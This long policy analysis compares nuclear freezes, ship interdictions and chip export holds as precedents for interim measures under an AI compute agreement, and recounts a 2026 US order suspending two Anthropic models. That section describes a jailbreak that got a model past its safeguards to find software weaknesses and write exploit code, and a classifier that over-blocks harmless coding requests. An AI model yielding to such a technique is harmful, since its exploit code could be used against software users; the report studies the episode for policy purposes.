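Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026), and the inspectors left.

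The first attempt to bring inspectors back was an understanding that Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, reached in Cairo on 9 September 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, as the IAEA (2025) told its Board, but they had not entered the bombed ones. Iran had warned that it would abandon the Cairo arrangement if the old UN resolutions returned, and it formally abandoned it in November, after another critical vote by the Board. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2025), blamed the situation on the American and Israeli attacks.

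Inspectors kept visiting undamaged sites until the next war. In February 2026 Grossi joined talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. Less than two weeks later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all its checks in the country. On 2 March the IAEA (2026) had no sign that nuclear sites had been hit and could not get a reply from Iran's regulator. Nuclear facilities came under attack later in the war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Inspectors returned at the beginning of June, but only to the Bushehr power plant.

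The newest freeze came out of that war. In mid-June 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) transcribes it as a US official read it to reporters. Under the memorandum, Iran would maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme while the two sides negotiated for up to 60 days, extendable by mutual consent. The United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

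The clause contained no numbers and gave inspectors no right to check compliance. The memorandum mentioned a monitoring mechanism but left its creation for later. The clause also lacked a baseline. The IAEA (2026) had told its Board on 8 June that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites, including of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium it had not verified for a year. Nobody outside Iran could have said what the status quo was, or therefore whether Iran was keeping to it.

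The two sides disagreed about inspections within days. The US government announced that Iran would invite inspectors back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). Two days later, a senior Iranian diplomat ruled out access to the bombed sites before a final agreement and an end to sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026).

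The memorandum that contained the freeze also covered the fighting in Lebanon, an American naval blockade, oil exports and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and a failure in any of these could undermine the rest. Iran's state-run Press TV, in *US MoU commitments broken the moment they were spoken* (2026), accuses the United States of restoring sanctions and launching strikes within weeks. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an agreement.

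On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can block any response. In November Iran told the IAEA that it would not even discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks (Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026)). Inspectors had entered only one site, Bushehr, in the preceding quarter. On 5 December Araghchi said the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks, while an Iranian naval commander vowed to break the blockade (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

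Military attacks have probably interrupted Iran's enrichment more thoroughly than any resolution did, but they also left inspectors without most of their knowledge of the program. Iran had told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began. According to Newsday, the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran now has an extra reason for secrecy, since anything it tells inspectors could help someone choose the next targets.

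A strike on the warehouse would leave A with a similar problem. A could destroy all 10,000 chips and never learn whether a checkpoint had already left the building.

### Agreed and imposed freezes compared

| Freeze | Basis | What stopped | Who checked | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Agreed | Plutonium production | Resident IAEA inspectors | 8 years |
| Iran, 2003–2006 | Agreed, not binding | Enrichment, and for a time all related work | IAEA | 26 months for enrichment, 8½ for the full list |
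| Resolution 1696, 2006 | Imposed | Nothing | IAEA, which reported the refusal | Never began |
| Iran, interim deal | Agreed | Expansion and higher enrichment | IAEA, with daily access | 24 months |
| Iran, memorandum of 2026 | Agreed during a war | Unknown | Nobody | 60 days at most |

The three agreed freezes that inspectors verified each lasted nearly two years or longer, while the freeze ordered by the Security Council never took effect. Verification seems to have mattered as well as consent, since the one agreed freeze that inspectors did not verify ran out in two months.

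This is weak evidence for a general rule. Four of the five freezes involve the same country, whose government distrusted the United States throughout. The comparison is also biased against imposed measures, because the Council gave its order only after Iran had abandoned a voluntary suspension. A government that accepts a freeze willingly never receives such an order. In the agreed cases, the suspect also received oil, money or the promise of trade, so nobody can separate the effect of consent from that of the incentives.

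A long freeze does not always succeed either. North Korea's freeze lasted four times as long as the interim deal with Iran, but by its end North Korea was closer to a second route to the bomb. The interim deal led to an agreement that limited Iran's programme much more tightly for a few years.

These bargains were also all between unequal parties. The United States was far stronger than North Korea or Iran and never had to let their inspectors into its own plants. If A and B were the United States and China, each would expect any freeze to apply to both, and neither could easily compensate the other for accepting it.

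The nuclear freezes also took a long time to arrange. In 1994, four months passed between Carter's visit and the Agreed Framework. After the 2013 interim deal was signed, technical talks took another 57 days, and Iran kept enriching uranium to 20% in the meantime. A government that waited until it suspected a violation to negotiate the terms of a freeze would be too late to stop a training run.

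## Ships and chips stopped on suspicion

Stopping a cargo takes much less negotiation than freezing a nuclear programme. A government can turn a ship away or refuse an export licence within a day, usually without a confrontation like the American quarantine of Cuba in 1962, the best-known naval stop. The most useful case for an AI agreement is probably the *Yinhe*, because the target was China and the suspicion was wrong.

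### The *Yinhe*

In late July 1993 the CIA received intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two chemicals to Iran. One was thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and the other was thionyl chloride, which can be used to make nerve gas. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a thesis that draws on interviews with American and Chinese officials, reports that the agency had a copy of the ship's manifest. John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief China analyst, said that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold", in recollections excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst 2018).

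The cargo was easiest to check in a Chinese port. But the CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence if it learned of the suspicion, so the United States waited until the ship had sailed before demanding that it turn back and unload. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the manifest but could not open it because the containers were too close together.

In early August China investigated and reported that neither chemical was on board, and President Jiang Zemin personally assured the American ambassador, Stapleton Roy, that this was true. Roy told Washington that the assurance was probably sound, because a new president with a weak political base would not risk his credibility over a minor cargo. The White House pressed on anyway. The Independent's *US cargo threat* reported that Secretary of State Warren Christopher had announced that the United States had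 "reliable information" and was determined to inspect the ship. After committing itself publicly, the United States would have been embarrassed to let the *Yinhe* go.

American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* towards the Gulf. China refused to let anyone board it at sea. Iran and the United Arab Emirates would not let it dock, and American diplomats spent days looking for a Gulf state that would accept it for inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The ship waited at sea for about three weeks and ran low on water and fuel. By 24 August the governments were close to a deal under which it would dock at Dammam and Saudi officials would direct the search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993).

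The inspectors went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then searched the rest of the roughly 600 containers. On 4 September the State Department admitted that the inspectors had found neither chemical.

Four years later, at a hearing published as the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Proliferation* (1997), Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, explained that the United States had information that the goods "were intended to be loaded", "and so we assumed that they were". He still thought the intelligence agencies had done a good job, and they may have, but a plan to load a cargo is weak evidence that it is on board. Tkacik never found out whether China had set a trap or the container had missed the ship.

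A's evidence about the warehouse has a similar gap. Missing chips and new cooling equipment suggest that B could carry out a large training run, but not that it is doing so.

### What the mistake cost

China demanded a public apology and $13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. At the rent assumed earlier, leaving 10,000 chips idle for 18 days would cost that much. The State Department called the incident "unfortunate", but the United States never apologised or paid.

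Refusing probably did more harm than it avoided. Medeiros writes that some Chinese officials had privately been willing to believe American information over their own government's investigation, and that the incident disillusioned them. State television broadcast the final inspection across China, and most viewers had never encountered the subject of weapons exports before. Chinese media brought up the *Yinhe* again in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, when an American surveillance plane made an emergency landing on Hainan.

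The mistake also made it easier for China to deny a separate accusation that was probably true. In August 1993 the United States had imposed sanctions over a transfer of Chinese missile technology to Pakistan. Chinese officials argued that if American intelligence could be wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles. Einhorn told the senators in 1997 that his government was still confident the transfer had taken place.

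Chinese accounts also claim that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation signal. Whether or not it did, Chinese media cite this as a reason China built BeiDou, its own navigation system. A government that thinks a foreign power has switched off a service it relied on will want a replacement, and it would presumably also want to replace AI chips that need a foreign operating licence.

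Some Americans drew the opposite lesson. A *Washington Post* editorial that Medeiros quotes called the inspection a valuable precedent for vigilant arms control. Cooperation also continued, and in October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles above an internationally agreed size. Medeiros points out that relations had soured in 1992, when the United States sold fighter aircraft to Taiwan, so the *Yinhe* incident cannot explain all the mistrust that followed.

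A quieter hold on loans for business with China went better. In 1995 the United States learned that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan ring magnets for enriching uranium, but it could not establish that China's leaders had known. For three months, Einhorn said, American officials acted as if sanctions were already in force and approved no Export-Import Bank loans for such business. Withholding the loans was retorsion, so it required no proof of a breach. The hold ended in May 1996, when China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection.

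Einhorn, who was defending his own government's record, thought the threat of sanctions had helped and that an implicit threat often works better than the sanctions themselves. Still, the bank could resume lending at any time, nobody had to search Chinese property, and China could make a promise about its future conduct without admitting to anything it had already done.

### Two correct suspicions

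On 9 December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea at the request of the United States. According to Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, the United States had tracked the ship since shortly after it left North Korea and apparently feared it was heading for Iraq. The boarding party found 15 Scud missiles and 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket fuel under sacks of cement, according to Ahlström's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005).

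The ship was flying no flag, which gave the Spanish navy the right to stop and search it. Yemen then protested that it had bought the missiles on board. The White House concluded that no international law forbade the sale and that the United States had no clear authority to seize the cargo. It released the ship after two days, and the missiles reached Yemen on 14 December. North Korea called the search piracy and demanded an apology and compensation, even though the Americans had been right about the cargo.

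The law may not have been the only reason for the release. Yemen was helping the United States against terrorism, and it promised to buy no more North Korean missiles, as it had twice before. Al-Bab's *The 'So San' affair* mentions experts who thought the Americans would have found a legal ground to confiscate the cargo if the buyer had been Iran.

The *BBC China* case was much less contentious. In late September 2003, American and British intelligence services discovered that this German-owned freighter was carrying parts for uranium centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. The German government and the shipping company helped divert it to southern Italy after it passed through the Suez Canal, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. Investigators found several thousand components (DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*). Nobody had to challenge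 Libya at sea because the company had no reason to protect the cargo and cooperated.

| | *Yinhe*, 1993 | *So San*, 2002 | *BBC China*, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence beforehand | Manifest and signs of a plan to load chemicals | Tracking from North Korea | Intelligence on the shipment from Dubai |
| Length of hold | About a month, including three weeks at sea | Two days | Short diversion, but the parts were kept |
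| Legal basis | China's consent, given under pressure | No flag | Cooperation of the owner and Germany |
| Finding | No chemicals | Missiles that Yemen could lawfully buy | Centrifuge parts |
| Reaction | China demanded an apology and $13 million | Yemen and North Korea protested | Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December |

American officials said the seizure had helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programmes. It may have, but Libya had been negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States since March. The seizure stopped only part of the supply. The seized cargo was the fourth shipment from a factory in Malaysia, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. Another consignment of centrifuge parts, which Libya itself disclosed, escaped notice and reached the country in March 2004, Business Recorder reported.

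If an agreement on AI chips doesn't state which shipments are forbidden, a government may stop a cargo, find exactly what it expected and still have to let it go, as happened with the *So San*. The *BBC China* case suggests asking the carrier or the seller for help before confronting the buyer.

The United States responded to the *So San* by seeking more cooperation of this kind. In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to help one another stop weapons cargoes. It gives them no new legal powers, as Boese notes in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. But the United States made agreements with countries that register many ships, including Panama and Liberia, to speed up permission for searches. A similar agreement for chips could name an official in each country who must answer a request within hours.

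### The holds that stay secret

Governments keep most such operations quiet, sometimes even from their partners, to protect their sources, so none of these ships is typical. In 2008 the United States described five lesser-known cases, which Boese summarises in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*. A European government refused an export licence for coolers that Iran could have used in a nuclear reactor. Port authorities found missile-testing equipment on its way to Syria and sent it back to the United States. Two other shipments, one of steel plates and one of a rocket-fuel ingredient, also went back to where they came from. In the fifth case, a country refused to let a Syrian plane bound for North Korea cross its airspace, and the flight never took place.

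These holds seem to have caused little trouble, but they are not a fair sample either. The United States selected them as successes and probably would not have included a mistaken search. The *Yinhe* case is famous because it went wrong in public, and American officials publicised the *BBC China* because it reflected well on their policy. Two former officials wrote in 2008 of "dozens" of interdictions. A would most like to know how often such suspicions are right, but nobody can say without knowing how many cargoes governments stopped and then released after finding nothing wrong.

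### Letters and temporary orders

Most holds on technology do not involve stopping a ship. The US Commerce Department can require a company to get an export licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, so called because the requirement applies once officials have informed the company of it. The letter can cover particular products, customers or countries, and it takes effect immediately. Clarke, in *US tells TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI, GPU chips*, contrasts it with the lengthy process of drafting a regulation. The letter does not need an expiry date, and officials do not have to publish it or show that anyone has broken a rule. The company can apply for a licence, but if officials do not answer, the effect is the same as a ban.

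A temporary denial order is closer to courts' interim measures. It bars a named person or company from taking part in exports covered by American law. The Commerce Department can issue it without first hearing the target, but must show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation. Under the rules, a violation is imminent if it is either very likely or about to happen. The order lasts for up to 180 days, and the target can appeal. To renew it, officials must make a written case before it expires.

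Of the two, the denial order would be the better model for an AI agreement, because it has a standard of evidence, a time limit and a way to object. But the time limit does little to constrain the Commerce Department, which both requests and grants renewals. The department first issued an order against the Iranian airline Mahan Air in March 2008 and was still renewing it more than fifteen years later. It says the airline kept evading the restrictions, which may well justify every renewal.

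### The TSMC halt

In autumn 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, and found a chip that TSMC had manufactured. TSMC told the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese customer whose design matched the chip. The department then ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips, made with 7-nanometre or finer technology, to China from 11 November (The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China*, 2024).

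TSMC's hold covered only the customer it had reason to suspect. The government's hold also affected companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, which had to wait for American permission to get their advanced chips, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. The broader hold was harder to evade, since Huawei could have avoided TSMC's by ordering through another company. But most of the companies affected were not suspected of anything, so they had nothing to disprove and no way to end the hold.

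Both holds came late. RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC had already made nearly three million chips of the matching design, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. If each chip had only a fifth of an H100's computing power, three million would equal 60 warehouses like B's.

The investigation moved much more slowly than the halt. In January 2025, the United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and issued a general rule that treats advanced chips as restricted unless an approved company vouches for them. In April, Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of an unauthorised sale, but five months after the letter the department had taken no official action against TSMC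 (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). By then a permanent rule had replaced the hold, although no one had publicly established what TSMC knew.

China's reaction to the letter is hard to isolate because the United States announced a much larger package of chip controls on 2 December 2024. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three are useful in electronics or weapons.

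### Chip holds in 2025 and 2026

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In mid-July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. The hold had lasted about three months, and Nvidia had recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on chips and orders it could not use.

Lifting the hold removed the legal restriction but did not restore the Chinese market for the H20 or customers' confidence in it. Chinese regulators had noticed proposals in the US Congress to require location tracking in exported chips, and at the end of July they summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors. Nvidia denied that it did, but the regulators later discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip.

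A second hold showed how easily such measures become bargaining tools. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for sales of chip-design software to China. It withdrew the requirement about five weeks later, after the two governments reached a deal that included Chinese exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. No Chinese company had to show that it was using the software lawfully. If the same department held a shipment under an AI agreement, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask what the department wanted in exchange for its release.

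China has retaliated most visibly against broad rules. In late September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Both governments suspended their new export rules for a year in November, about six weeks after the US extension, but by then China's controls had threatened factories all over the world.

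By contrast, the United States was slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips after June 2024, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That would buy about 150,000 H100s at the price used earlier. Investigators suspected that some of the chips were going to China. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police.

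The seller therefore placed the first hold, months after the government became suspicious. Senator Maria Cantwell, an opposition Democrat, accuses the department of ignoring warnings from three other departments and suspending its investigation after Nvidia intervened (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). According to the joint statement, however, the investigation passed to the Justice Department and is still open. On either account, Megaspeed shows that the power to stop a shipment immediately helps little if officials are reluctant to use it.

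Trump approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China in December 2025. Every shipment must first travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review and an export licence, according to a letter from opposition members published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Like other routine checks, this one implies no accusation. But the government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips arrive, so it earns more if the sales go ahead. A government that profits from each sale is tempted to hold too few shipments, the opposite of A's temptation in the earlier model. The letter alleges that officials approved Chinese buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses.

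On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule would require licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil (Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports*, 2026). The Shenzhen summit still went ahead three days later. The rule has no condition for lifting it that is tied to a particular suspicion, so it is an ordinary export control rather than an interim measure.

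### Chips in a crate and chips in use

None of these holds would affect the chips already installed in the warehouse. Suppose another 10,000 are due on day six and A holds them for 30 days. B's run would still end on day twelve, but B would lose a month's use of the new chips, which is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 26 times the cap. The loss would affect later runs and would not be immediate, because technicians need time to install and test new chips.

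A shipment hold is therefore more useful against a state that is still building its capacity, or when the cap is high enough that reaching it takes months on a very large cluster. It is also easier to undo than most holds, as long as the seller keeps the chips for the original buyer and somebody pays for the delay.

Checking a held shipment of AI chips is harder than checking the *Yinhe*, where opening the containers was enough to resolve the suspicion. Opening a crate of chips would only confirm the paperwork, because the suspicion is about who will use the chips and for what. A's inspectors would have to visit the buyer's data centre, confirm that it exists and has room for the chips, and return later to count them. The hold could end after the first visit if B had agreed to the second.

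## The June 2026 US order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that immediately imposed a licence requirement on two AI models customers were already using. The same kind of letter, which applies to a single company, had halted TSMC's shipments in 2024. The department withdrew Anthropic's letter eighteen days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced model.

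### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

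Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

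On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 1 pm they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 pm. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary, according to News Times (2026).

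The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

The hold took effect about a day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after the letter. At that pace, A could stop the run in the warehouse at the end of day six, when it would be about half complete. But Anthropic obeyed in an evening because American prosecutors had legal power over it, and nobody in A's government has that power over B.

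The hold also shut out far more people than those named in the order. An operator can only make a hold as narrow as its records allow. For an AI agreement to permit a hold on one customer or training run, data centres will need to be able to separate that customer or run from the rest before anyone suspects a violation.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. An official told Axios that the order applied only to Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

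Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked very little. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the weaknesses found this way were minor and already known.

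Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those weaknesses. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

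Anthropic has the better evidence on what this jailbreak unlocked. It named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison, while the government has published no technical case. But officials may have worried that if one technique got past the safeguards, another might unlock abilities that weaker models don't have. Tests of the first technique cannot rule that out, and Anthropic itself thinks no safeguard can stop every jailbreak.

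The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* account that Herrera and Nolan relay. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

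Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for that evaluation, and that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Others saw it as punishment, because in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contracts. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme view of national security, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). A rival government would probably find US intentions even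 harder to judge than a former adviser did.

### How the hold ended

The order set no condition for lifting it. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what would end it, who would decide and what evidence he had relied on. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

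Senior Anthropic engineers had arrived in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider that impossible with today's methods, so requiring it before lifting the hold would have made the hold permanent. By 18 June the two sides were reportedly discussing a common way of judging how serious a jailbreak is, which was more achievable.

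On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

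By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. CAISI had tested the safeguards. Anthropic had also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and report malicious activity.

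None of this settled whether the June suspicion was right. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they did think that of the old ones, the order looks hard to justify, but this is the company's own summary of a government opinion, published on the day it got its models back. Like the 1996 American hold on loans for business with China, the order ended with promises instead of a finding, so nobody had a reason to compensate Anthropic or its customers for a possible false alarm.

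### What did not go back

| | Before 12 June | After the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Open to the public | Open to the public again |
| Mythos 5 | A small group of partners | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |
| Harmless coding requests | Fable 5 blocked some | Fable 5 blocks more |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary cooperation | Wider early access, promised by Anthropic |
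| A further order | No precedent | Commerce reserves the right to impose one |

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the technical repair left users with a slightly worse product than the one the government had stopped. Anthropic says it will reduce these false flags but has not published how common they are.

Anthropic's new commitments go well beyond the jailbreak. The company will let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, set aside computing power for government research, and create teams to work on shared priorities. Some of this extends Anthropic's existing work, and it may be good policy. But a government that gains such commitments from a hold has a reason to impose another, regardless of the evidence.

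Lutnick could also restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. A temporary denial order would have had a time limit and given Anthropic a right to appeal.

Other developers also drew lessons from the episode. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved. An executive order of 2 June had described early government access to models as voluntary. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has other tools it can use if they do not cooperate.

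### Customers and foreign governments

The harm was limited because the models had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that employs developers in Canada, was building Fable 5 into its software for lawyers. It sued the government in June, arguing that the department had no authority to restrict access to a model running in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*).

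The available figures don't show customers leaving Anthropic in large numbers. In July, 43.5% of American businesses paid the company, 1.1 percentage points more than in June, according to spending data in Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Businesses adopted Fable 5 more slowly than expected, though the hold may not be the reason.

The growing use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is weak evidence that the order drove customers away from American developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes companies' requests to many different models. Open-weight models handled 29% of its traffic in June, up from 11% in April. Users have a reason to prefer these models after such an order, because the government cannot take away a model they have already downloaded. But the order came in mid-June, when most of the two-month period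 had already passed. On OpenRouter, a similar service, the four most-used models were already Chinese in the week the order arrived (Fortune (2026)). Their much lower prices are probably enough to explain this.

Investors' fears are harder to measure. FutureSearch, which had forecast the order's effects on Anthropic's valuation and stock-market listing, reran its forecasts after the US lifted the order and concluded that half to three-quarters of the damage in its pessimistic scenarios had gone. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still warned that it could face similar orders, which could harm its reputation whatever their outcome (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

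Foreign governments reacted within days. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they did not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). France's advisory council on AI described the shutdown as a wake-up call in *Dependence Day?* (2026). Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch", according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

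So far these governments have only made statements, and it will take years to see whether new European or Canadian models follow. The statements are still a warning for anyone designing holds, because the US government suspected none of these governments of anything, yet they responded much as China did after the *Yinhe*, by talking about replacing a foreign-run service.

### A company is not a rival state

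In the decision model, much of the harm from a hold depends on whether the target retaliates. Anthropic could only object in public. It was preparing to sell shares, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and its staff and computers were largely within the government's reach. By September, Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic" and reporting that the company had done what the government asked (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). Good relations returned because Anthropic, the weaker side, gave way. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether China would tolerate a hold imposed by the United States, or whether the United States would tolerate one imposed by China.

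Stopping a finished model is also simpler than stopping a training run. The feared harm came from people using the model, so cutting off access stopped it. No chips had to sit idle, and Anthropic could restore service without repeating any work. Both sides could keep testing the same model during the hold. In the warehouse case, inspectors would have to use logs and checkpoints that B controls to reconstruct what the chips had been doing.

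Even under these favourable conditions, checking was slow. Partial access was restored after 14 days and full access after 18, although the company sent engineers to Washington within two days and the dispute started from a single technique that anyone could repeat. In 18 days, the warehouse's 10,000 chips could do about 16 times the computation that the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows. A seven-day order would have expired on 19 June, with no agreement reached and the jailbreak still unrepaired. A short expiry date protects an innocent target, but it would be safe for the side that suspects a violation only if testing were faster.

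### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The year before, a suspension did cross a border. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's email and other cloud services in India, although neither Indian nor American law required it to.

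Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft was withholding data and software that Nayara had paid for. It also moved its email to an Indian provider. By 30 July, when the case came before the court, Microsoft had restored the services. The suspension had lasted about eight days, and the European sanctions were still in force.

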